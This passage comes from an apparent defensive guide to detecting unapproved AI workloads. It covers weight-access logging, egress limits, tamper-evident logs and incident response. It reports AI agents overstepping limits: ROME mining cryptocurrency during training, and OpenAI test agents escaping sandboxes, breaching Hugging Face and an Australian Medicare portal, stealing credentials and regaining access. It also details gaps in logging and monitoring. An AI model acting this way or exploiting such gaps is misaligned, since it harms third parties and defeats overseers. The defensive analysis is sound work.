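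A cloud provider usually can't read a tenant's proxy log, so it would have to ask the tenant what the job is doing. With only 3% of alerts real, it should probably first ask without accusing the tenant of anything.

### When the unapproved work is inference

Even a perfect training classifier would miss many unregistered workloads, because it identifies only the type of work, not which model is running or whether anyone approved it. If an employee starts an unregistered copy of Heron and uses it to answer requests, the classifier will correctly label the job as inference, which is also how it labels the approved staff assistant.

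The classifier would be most useful against a tenant that declares inference but trains a model, or an intruder who uses a hijacked model server for training. It wouldn't distinguish an approved training job from one that uses forbidden data. It also wouldn't detect an agent that switches from repairing tests to another task on the same model, since both tasks are inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp wanted their classifier to work on models it had never seen, so it had to rely on features that models share. An operator looking for one particular model needs features that differ between models. Some research suggests that such features exist. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues, who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. But structure can't distinguish an approved copy of Heron from a stolen copy or from a version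 that someone has fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, because all three have the same structure.

More detailed GPU counters can distinguish some kinds of inference from others. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, so an operator couldn't leave WAVE on.

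Kimpson's detector comes closer to what an operator wants to know because it checks whether the GPU is doing its declared work. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, while a training classifier raised no alarm. It might therefore catch a cryptocurrency miner that the training classifier would miss. But its score doesn't show what the undeclared work is. Kimpson also tested it with only one AI model, so the results leave open whether it would detect a different model answering requests on the same GPU.

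A detector sensitive enough to notice a change of model might also react to ordinary changes in the approved model. When Kimpson made a reference from about four minutes of a single day's inference, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. References recorded over several days worked much better, but a company that updates its model every few weeks would have to keep recording new ones.

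When an unapproved copy of a model only answers requests, the operator will usually learn more from the log of who read the weights file than from power readings.

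## Logging access to model weights, data and outside networks

A model can't answer requests until a program has loaded its weights into memory. If the weights are in storage that the operator controls, the storage service can record who read them and when. The operator can then check each read against the register.

Administrative logs record changes to cloud resources, and data-access logs record reads and writes of stored data. Model request logs and network logs also help operators follow an unregistered workload. Model request logs record calls to a model. Some contain only the caller, the time and the model's name, while others include the whole prompt and reply. Network logs record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but usually not the contents.

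### What cloud providers record by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure keep an administrative log for every customer by default, but they log file reads only if the customer asks. The table uses AWS's prices as of July 2026 and the retention periods in Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*. The price of Azure's activity log comes from the software vendor Binadox.

| Log | On by default | Contents | Retention | Price |
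|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS management events | Yes | Changes to machines, permissions and other resources, plus some calls to models | 90 days | First copy free, further copies $2.00 per 100,000 events |
| AWS data events | No | Reads, writes and deletions of stored files | The customer's choice | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage |
| AWS model invocation log | No | Prompts, replies, callers and token counts | The customer's choice | Storage charges |
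| Google Admin Activity log | Yes, always | Changes to machines, permissions and other resources | 400 days, fixed | Free |
| Google Data Access log | No, except for the BigQuery database service | Reads and writes of stored data, and reads of settings | 30 days, adjustable from 1 to 3,650 | Google charges for it |
| Azure activity log | Yes, always | Changes to resources, but not usually reads | 90 days | Free |
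| Azure resource logs for storage | No | Reads, writes and deletions of stored files | Depends on the destination | Depends on the destination |

The main reason for these defaults is volume. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says Data Access logs are off because they can be very large, and AWS's *Logging data events* also describes reads and writes as high-volume. A company that keeps the defaults will know who created the storage bucket (a named storage area) for its weights, but not who read them. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends switching on data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, which would include most companies' weights.

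A log may have gaps even after an administrator switches it on. AWS doesn't show data events in its 90-day event history, according to its *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. To log them, the customer has to set up a "trail", which copies events from CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, to the customer's own storage. On Azure, an administrator has to create a setting for each resource and select the categories to log, as Microsoft explained to a customer whose log contained reads and writes but no deletions. Reads from a new storage account will therefore go unlogged until somebody repeats the setup.

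Google Cloud doesn't log access to public files, so if someone made the weights public by mistake, the log would stop recording reads. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the log also omits the user's email and network address for some browser downloads. In those cases, an analyst would know that someone had downloaded the weights but would need other evidence to find out who.

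Default retention periods may also be too short. Suppose an intruder copies some weights on 1 March and the company finds out on 15 June, 106 days later. Google's Admin Activity log would still show who gave the intruder's account permission to read the weights. The equivalent entry in AWS's event history or Azure's activity log would have expired 16 days earlier. Google's Data Access log, if switched on, would have recorded the read itself, but that record would have been deleted at the end of March unless someone had extended the default 30-day retention period.

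According to an undated Google Cloud paper, retailers often have to keep logs for at least a year, with 90 days immediately available, and financial institutions often have to keep them for several years. A year also seems a sensible minimum for logs of reads of restricted weights. AWS's price list includes CloudTrail Lake, which keeps events for up to ten years, but according to CloudKeeper, another vendor, it closed to new customers on 31 May 2026. New customers can still use a trail to save log files in their own storage.

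### Matching each load to a registered job

Reads of the weights are a strong signal because few programs have a good reason to read a whole model. An operator could check them as follows:

1. Group reads by account, machine and time, because loading one model may take thousands of separate requests.
2. Find the register entry for that account and machine.
3. Check that the entry permits those weights and hasn't expired.
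4. Check that the scheduler or administrative log shows the registered job running at that time.
5. Raise an alert if any of these checks fails.

If the staff assistant's account read Heron 2.3 from a machine in cluster C, for example, the second step would find no matching entry.

Programs such as backups, malware scans and signature checks read weights without running the model, so each needs its own register entry. The operator then knows when to expect these reads and from which accounts. If a backup account normally reads Heron at 3 a.m. every day, a read by the same account at noon from a new GPU machine would be abnormal.

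Logging these reads costs very little. If a server fetches Heron's 60 GB in 8 MB pieces, one load makes 7,500 requests. A company that loaded Heron 100 times a day would generate 22.5 million events in a 30-day month:

22,500,000 / 100,000 × $0.10 = $22.50

AWS lets customers limit logging to particular buckets, users or operations, so the company could log only reads of the weights. The security tool Prowler instead recommends logging reads from every current and future bucket, because otherwise intruders or insiders can take data without leaving an audit trail. Broader logging matters for weights because people copy them. If an engineer saves a second copy of Heron in a bucket for temporary files, a log limited to the official weights bucket will record the read that made the copy but not later reads of the copy.

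At AWS's price, logging 300 million data events a month costs $300, plus storage. Many companies with GPU clusters can probably afford to log every bucket. A company that streams billions of small training files might instead log reads from every bucket except those holding training data, and regularly search the excluded buckets for weights files.

### One server in five log entries

Suppose the engineer who set up the unregistered Heron server is called Ines Varga. Tom Reyes, the staff assistant's deputy owner, gives her access to the weights, and she compresses them on her development machine, dev-07, before copying them to the rented machine, demo-3. If every relevant log is on, an analyst could see this:

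| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Administrative | Reyes gives Varga's account permission to read Heron 2.3 |
| 09:31 | Data-access | Varga's account reads 60 GB of weights from dev-07 |
| 10:48 | Administrative | Varga's account starts demo-3, with one GPU |
| 11:02 | Network | dev-07 sends 15 GB to demo-3 |
| 11:20 | Network | demo-3 exchanges 3 MB with an outside address |

The permission at 09:12 isn't suspicious, because owners often give colleagues access. The read at 09:31 raises an alert if dev-07 has no register entry that permits reading Heron's weights, and the operator could then contact Varga 77 minutes before demo-3 exists. If dev-07 has a broad entry for development work, the read matches that entry, and the first mismatch is demo-3.

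The 15 GB transfer suggests that demo-3 is for running a compressed copy of the model whose weights Varga read that morning. The transfer is a quarter of the size of those weights, which is what compressing them from 16 bits per weight to 4 would produce. The transfer at 11:20 is small enough to be a conversation with the model, although it could also be a software update. The model request log has no entries because Varga's server doesn't use the company's proxy.

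With default settings, the company would have only the entries for 09:12 and 10:48. They show that an engineer received a permission and rented a GPU, which probably happens every day.

Alerts also take time to arrive. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* says audit log entries arrive within seconds, while Microsoft Azure makes activity log entries available within 3 to 20 minutes. CloudTrail doesn't send live alerts by itself, as CloudKeeper points out, so AWS customers have to connect it to a service that does.

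### Where the trail breaks

The data-access log covers only reads from the storage service. Operators often keep a copy of the weights on a GPU machine's own disk, or on a fast disk that several machines share, so that a model server can restart quickly. If the staff assistant loads Heron from central storage on Monday and someone starts a second server from the cached copy on Friday, the log will have no entry for the second load.

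A sensor on the machine could record which programs open the cached files. The operator could also encrypt the cached copy and make each program request the key from a central service, which would log every load. Deleting the cache when a registered job ends is simpler, but the next job would have to fetch the weights again, which would take about 13 minutes for a 1 TB model over a 10-gigabit connection.

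A company's data-access log never records weights that come from outside, because an engineer can download an open-weight model from a public website and run it on a company GPU without touching the company's storage. The download should appear in the network log as a large incoming transfer, but a file brought in on a portable drive won't. For these models, the operator has to rely on disk searches, process inspections and GPU accounting, which find a model regardless of where it came from.

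Disk snapshots can also contain weights. AWS classifies direct snapshot reads as a separate type of data event, so a rule that covers only storage buckets will miss them. If someone creates a new disk from a snapshot, the administrative log should record its creation, but the storage bucket's log won't show later reads from that disk.

An intruder who uses an approved model server, or an agent that starts an unapproved task on its usual model, doesn't load the weights again, so the weight-access log won't record a new load. To detect either one, the operator needs to look at requests to the model.

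### Logging requests to a model

It can be hard to tell which logging is on by default in Bedrock, AWS's managed model service. Customers can reach Bedrock through two endpoints, or network addresses, called bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and AWS logs them differently.

CloudTrail records ordinary model calls to Amazon Bedrock's bedrock-runtime endpoint by default. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each entry includes the caller, network address, time and model. Prompts and replies go to a separate log, which is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Calls to Bedrock's agents are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record until someone turns on logging for them.

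On bedrock-mantle, even ordinary model calls are data events. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that searches written for the other endpoint won't find them, because the log entries have a different source. The log of full prompts and replies doesn't cover this endpoint. If a team switches its software to bedrock-mantle, the security team could see that team's model calls fall to zero and conclude that the project has ended.

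By default, CloudTrail records the creation of fine-tuning jobs on bedrock-mantle. A company with default settings could therefore find out that an employee had trained a model there, but not that anyone had used one.

Counting log entries can also overstate the number of calls. When a model streams its reply piece by piece, CloudTrail on bedrock-runtime adds a second entry at the end with the token counts, so 10,000 streamed calls produce 20,000 entries. Analysts can still compare the token counts with the proxy's log.

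Bedrock fills in most of the request log itself, including the caller's identity, but callers can add labels such as a team name. An analyst should rely on the identity and treat the labels as unverified, since an intruder could label every request "platform team".

A company that runs its own model servers has to set up its own logging, usually through a proxy. Red Canary notes that some command-line AI tools save a history of prompts on the user's computer, which could help reconstruct what an agent was asked to do. An agent with access to that computer may be able to edit the history, so a copy stored elsewhere is more reliable.

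### Limiting what leaves the network

Egress is network traffic that leaves the operator's environment. Weights are large, so a limit on egress bandwidth sets a minimum time for stealing them:

transfer time = size in bits / bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to leave. At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Smaller models leave much faster:

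| Weights | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, compressed | 15 GB | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Heron | 60 GB | 48 seconds | 80 minutes | 5.6 days |
| A larger model | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |

The limit only helps if someone stops the transfer in time. Suppose a security team needs 30 minutes to notice an alert and cut the connection. At 100 megabits per second, 22.5 GB would have left by then. That is more than the whole compressed copy of Heron, but only about 2% of the 1 TB model, and that 2% is useless without the rest.

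Model servers can often manage with a much lower limit, because they mostly send text. The staff assistant's eight GPUs can each handle about 2 million tokens an hour. At roughly four bytes per token, even if all 16 million tokens were replies, the server would send:

16 million × 4 bytes = 64 MB an hour ≈ 0.14 megabits per second

Formatting and encryption add to this, but a limit of 1 megabit per second would probably still be more than enough. A cluster that sends video or large datasets to customers couldn't work under such a limit, which is a good reason to keep weights on machines that don't do those jobs.

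The limit also has to apply to all the machines together, because 100 machines that can each send 100 megabits per second can send 10 gigabits per second combined. An operator that only looks at daily totals could miss a transfer that lasts for months, so it should also keep a running total for each outside destination.

At least two AI developers have said publicly that they limit outgoing network traffic. In 2024 OpenAI described a research environment that allows outgoing traffic only to listed destinations. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth to protect its model weights. Both are the companies' own accounts. The two approaches work well together because a list of permitted destinations also blocks small transfers to unlisted destinations, which a bandwidth limit would allow.

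An agent can send commands to a machine outside the company using very little bandwidth. At about 500 bytes each, 2,000 commands a day total 1 MB, which even a connection limited to 1 megabit per second could carry in eight seconds.

Calls to outside model services are small too. An agent that sends 20 million tokens a week to another company's model sends about 80 MB, and the replies don't count towards the limit because they are incoming traffic. The outside model's weights never cross the company's network. The agent could therefore run most of its inference on the outside model without noticeably increasing the company's outgoing traffic.

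To find this traffic, the operator has to look at where it goes as well as its volume. Red Canary recommends learning which outside connections AI tools normally make and investigating unexpected ones. It also suggests limiting which outside services a container may reach. The operator can block direct connections to known model services so that every call must go through the proxy.

Destination lists are less useful when an agent has a good reason to contact a service that it could also misuse. If the company already uses an outside model provider, approved and unapproved calls go to the same address, and encryption hides their contents from the network log. The proxy can still distinguish the calls by account and compare each account's token use with its budget. Destination lists help even less when an agent needs to browse the whole web, because almost any address could be legitimate.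 In that case, it makes sense to keep the agent on machines that can't read the weights.

### Protecting the logs

An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to delete logs or switch them off. Google's Admin Activity log and Azure's activity log are partly protected because customers can't edit or disable them, but logs that customers set up themselves need more care.

A company can send its logs to a separate cloud account that only a few security staff can use, so that an intruder who takes over a research account can't delete the copies. The intruder could still stop new entries from being recorded, so the operator should raise an alert when anyone changes a logging setting or a log unexpectedly stops. AWS suggests a separate account for the logs of its agent gateway, though mainly to keep events from several systems organised in one place.

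AWS requires Bedrock's log of prompts and replies to be sent to a destination in the same account and region as the model calls, so the company itself has to copy the log to the logging account.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones for a set period. On Google Cloud, for instance, an administrator can lock a log bucket's retention policy, according to a guide by the vendor Inventive HQ. The lock also applies to mistakes, so if an application writes a customer's password into the log, the company may have to keep it there for a year.

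A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone manages to edit the stored file. The logging program calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

new hash = H(previous hash + entry)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The example below uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 Reyes gives Varga permission to read Heron | 0000 | 7c1e |
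| 09:31 Varga reads 60 GB of weights from dev-07 | 7c1e | b04a |
| 10:48 Varga starts demo-3 | b04a | 52f9 |

Suppose somebody changes "60 GB" to "6 GB" in the 09:31 entry. When an auditor recalculates that entry's hash, the result no longer matches the recorded value, b04a. If the editor also replaces b04a with the new hash, the hash of the 10:48 entry no longer matches, because it was calculated from b04a. Deleting the 09:31 entry causes the same mismatch.

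Someone with full control of the file could recalculate every hash after the change and produce a consistent chain, so the operator has to save the latest hash somewhere else. If the logging account received the hash 52f9 at 11:00, a rewritten chain would end in a different value and the auditor would notice. The auditor can also use the saved hash to tell whether someone has removed the last entry, since the shorter chain would otherwise look valid. Entries written after 11:00 can still be rewritten until the operator saves another hash, so a busy system should save one every few minutes.

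A hash chain can't show that an event is missing if it was never logged. If the data-access log was off at 09:31, the chain would go directly from the permission to demo-3, and every hash would be correct. It also can't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. If an intruder used Varga's password, the chain would preserve an entry with her name on it.

The operator needs a record from another system to find events missing from a log. If the network log shows dev-07 receiving 60 GB from the storage service but the data-access log has no matching read, the operator should check the logging settings. A program that writes a short log entry every minute can also help, because a ten-minute gap in those entries shows when logging stopped.

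### Logging prompts and personal data

Storage is rarely a good reason to avoid logging prompts. At 180 million tokens a day, the staff assistant would produce about 720 MB of text, or 263 GB a year. The bigger concern is that staff may ask the assistant about an illness, a complaint against a manager or a customer's account, and a year of these conversations would be very attractive to an intruder.

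Most of the checks in this section don't need the prompts. The operator can find an unfamiliar caller, an unexpected model or an unusual number of tokens from the caller's identity, the time, the model's name and the token counts. The operator needs the prompts when the caller and model are approved and only the task is wrong, as with a repurposed agent. Prompts also help an investigator work out what an intruder did with a hijacked model server.

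One reasonable compromise is to keep the basic details of every request for a year and to log full prompts only for agents. Agents' prompts can also contain personal data, particularly if the agents read email or customer records, so the company could delete these prompts after 30 or 60 days unless an investigation needs them. For staff conversations, the company could turn on full logging for a single account if it has a specific suspicion and somebody outside the security team approves. It would not have that account's prompts from before the suspicion arose.

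Personal data can also reach logs that aren't supposed to contain it. AWS copies any labels a caller adds to a bedrock-mantle request into CloudTrail exactly as written, and warns customers not to put secrets in them. Data-access logs are also sensitive because they record which files each employee opened and when. Google Cloud requires a separate, more powerful role to read its Data Access logs, so a company can let engineers see administrative changes without letting them monitor their colleagues' work.

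The company should also log who reads the prompt log, and tell staff what it records. If employees think a manager can read everything they ask the approved assistant, some will probably take their questions to a model the company doesn't know about.

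## Investigating an alert and stopping the workload

An alert shows only that something doesn't match. An analyst has to find out whether a workload caused it, who owns that workload and what else the workload can reach. She may have to stop the workload before she knows all of this.

Suppose that at 02:20 on a Saturday a firewall raises an alert about a machine in cluster D that is sending data to an unfamiliar address. The machine is running a job for the test-repair agent, A-087. The analyst could proceed in this order:

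1. Confirm that the workload exists by checking a separate record, such as the machine's process list or power meter.
2. Find the owner. The register lists Luis Brandt, with Mei Lin as his deputy. The analyst should phone Brandt, because an intruder using his account could answer a message sent to it.
3. Match times across logs. The alert, the agent's commands, the scheduler's records and the account's logins should go on one timeline, all in the same time zone.
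4. Preserve the machine's memory and disks.
5. Cut off its network access and revoke its credentials.
6. Stop the job, along with any others that the same account has queued or set to restart.
7. Search other machines for copies of the program, the weights and the credentials.
8. Notify everyone affected, including other organisations whose systems the workload reached.

Analysts preserve evidence before stopping a workload because a running program's memory can contain commands, keys and details of open connections that disappear when the program ends. Deleting a container normally deletes its files too. But copying 2 TB of memory at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes, and 1.25 TB of data could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in that time. If data is leaving, the analyst should cut the network first, which doesn't erase the memory.

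### Matching times in the ROME case

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team that was training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud describes a case that was solved by matching times across logs. ROME learned by reinforcement learning, meaning it attempted many tasks, often by running code, and the training system rewarded successful attempts.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder.

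The violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and its records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those attempts, the team found that the agent had started the commands that caused the traffic, though nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. The agent had also opened an unapproved connection to an outside machine and used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

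The logged commands were important because timing alone couldn't rule out an intruder on the same servers. A single match in time proves especially little on a busy cluster. Suppose 1,000 agents are running and each spends 10% of its time running code. When an unrelated alert goes off, about 100 of them will be running code anyway. With five unrelated alerts at independent times, the expected number of agents that were running code during all five is:

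1,000 × 0.1^5 = 0.01

An agent that matches all five alerts is therefore probably connected to the traffic. With only two alerts, about ten agents would match by chance.

Most of the checks on registers and GPU-hours would have missed ROME's mining, because the training job was approved, the GPUs belonged to it, and GPUs are normally busy during training. The team reports that its first sign came from the firewall, not from its measurements of training progress. *Let It Flow* does not give dates, the number of alerts or the GPU-hours lost, so the length of the delay is unknown. But the violations recurred after the first alert, so at least some of the activity continued while the team was looking for the wrong cause.

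### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting software flaws and using credentials that other people had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

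The table shows the main signals before and after the break-in, based on OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software service, and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI's report doesn't describe one |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff | They traced it to the test and let the test continue |
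| 5 July | An alert after the shared service failed | OpenAI's incident responders | They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 13–16 July | Several security signals that together suggested a break-in | Hugging Face | It removed the intruder, rebuilt machines and disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI's incident responders | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

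OpenAI therefore had evidence of misbehaving agents well before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the on-call staff completed the first part of the investigation by finding out which workload had caused the alert, but they seem to have treated a known cause as harmless. On 5 July the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service, but their leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

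OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for these missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert on 19 July and every warning in the table that came before the break-in.

### When the breach began and who identified the cause

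Published start dates differ because they refer to different events. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the agents' behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. After the shared service came back up, agents first reached the internet through it at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. But Hugging Face recovered those actions from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used, so the earliest ones may not have happened on Hugging Face's own machines.

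The break-in is best dated to 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC that day. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. This fits Hugging Face's statement that the agents were inside its infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity it found on 26 May was connected with the July breach.

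Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which would be two to five days after the agents' first access on Saturday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

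Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's responders were investigating their own alert and still saw no connection to the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly the next day.

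Attribution took about nine days from the first access and four from Hugging Face's disclosure. It depended on two companies comparing credentials, which they could do only because OpenAI's responders had kept the files.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its evidence. The commercial AI models it tried refused to go through the more than 17,000 logged events because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. The company that runs Heron could use Heron for this, unless Heron was the model under investigation.

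### What Modal could see

Modal is a cloud company that runs customers' programs in containers. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents used one Modal customer's application as a relay for their activity. According to OpenAI, the agents gained full control inside the customer's container but didn't escape it. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

Modal was therefore in the position of a provider whose customer has an intruder. The account was genuine, and the customer had chosen to run the container. Like other providers, Modal could presumably see how much computing the container used and which addresses it contacted. The agents were running code there by 08:30 UTC on 9 July and were still using it at 22:59 on 12 July, more than three and a half days later. In that time the container contacted many outside services and joined Hugging Face's private network.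 Those connections may well have been unusual, but Modal would have needed to know what was normal for this application to recognise them.

The customer was probably in a better position to notice, because its application's request log could have shown unfamiliar callers. OpenAI's report doesn't mention an alert from either Modal or the customer.

### Stopping at once or watching longer

An analyst who stops a suspicious job immediately may never find out what else it was connected to. If she watches it for an hour first, she may discover a second machine, a stolen account or an outside address where the job sends its results. A human intruder may also notice that the job has ended and switch to another route that the analyst hasn't found.

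Agents can do a lot while operators watch a workload instead of stopping it. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created an administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone chose to wait, so the five and a half hours may be how long the investigation took. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

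For many jobs, a mistaken stop costs little in comparison. Suppose a training run on 64 GPUs saves its progress every hour. A half-hour pause wastes 32 GPU-hours, and restarting from the last saved state loses at most another 64. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is at most $288. Stopping the staff assistant for half an hour would interrupt everyone who uses it, so the company might require stronger evidence before stopping it.

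The analyst can sometimes stop a workload and preserve its memory for the investigation by cutting its network access and pausing the virtual machine, although not every platform can pause a machine with GPUs. The workload can't do any more harm, but she can't see where it would have connected next. For an agent with access to credentials or outside networks, this still seems a better default than letting it run and watching. Watching makes more sense for something like a forgotten demo on an isolated machine, where an extra hour costs a few dollars.

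OpenAI has since adopted a rule that on-call staff should pause an activity if monitoring flags something serious and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the test on 27 June, because the alert was genuine even though they knew its source. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

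The new rule applies to alerts from a system that reads the models' written reasoning and their actions. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which will largely determine whether staff can keep to a 30-minute limit.

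### Revoking credentials and finding copies

Stopping a process doesn't cancel the credentials it was using. If A-087's account can start jobs, any other program with the same credentials can start a replacement within minutes. Changing the password may not be enough, because cloud services issue temporary access tokens that can remain valid until they expire. If the agent had copied a 12-hour token issued at 02:00 to another machine, someone could use it until 14:00 unless the analyst also revoked it.

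The OpenAI incident shows how long this kind of access can last. On 13 July, agents obtained a key for creating administrator credentials on the shared service. Six days later, agents running on a different model found what the earlier activity had left behind and regained administrator access, without needing any process from 13 July to still be running.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. One administrator account, which an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July, lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests.

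SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run code. It recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. Short-lived credentials help most when the analyst doesn't know about every copy of a credential, because the copies she misses soon expire.

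The analyst should revoke all the credentials she knows about at nearly the same time. If she revokes them one by one over an afternoon, a program that is still running can use the remaining ones to create more. Shared accounts make this harder, because revoking their credentials stops the work of everyone who uses them, which gives her a reason to hesitate when she needs to act quickly.

Closing the route a workload used may not be enough if the same kind of workload starts again. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's responders removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the weaknesses they had found and put a rebuilt service online on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents were back on the internet. They had similar tasks and still had reason to look for a way out. On 20 July OpenAI prevented the test from running.

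An operator also has to look for other copies of the model, using the same disk searches, process inspections and GPU accounting used for any unregistered workload. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic. Such a copy is hard to find from requests or network activity, so the search should start from GPU memory and stored weights. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

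### Notifying the Australian government about the Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the government, dates the access to around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Most reports give the US date, 18 June.

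The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent may also have affected three other government systems.

No Australian agency noticed the access at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In September, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, reviewed its logs to check OpenAI's account of the agent's actions, so at least some evidence had been there for three months.

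OpenAI found the access while it was reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. TechRadar gives the date as 11 August, and Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia:

- At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems.
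- At 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 14 September, after a weekend, they began testing whether the weakness was real.
- On 15 September they confirmed it, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out.

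The portal therefore stayed online for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the affected company the same day it found the credentials.

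A first notice can go out before the investigation is complete. It could give the affected system, the time of access, what is still uncertain and the phone number of someone who can answer questions. The sender should also make sure that a person has read it. If this had happened, Services Australia could have looked for the weakness in August, less than two months after the agent gained access.

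Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The article also describes immediate reporting as one of Australia's new rules, which seems premature. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review, but the relevant one is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

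### How long detection took

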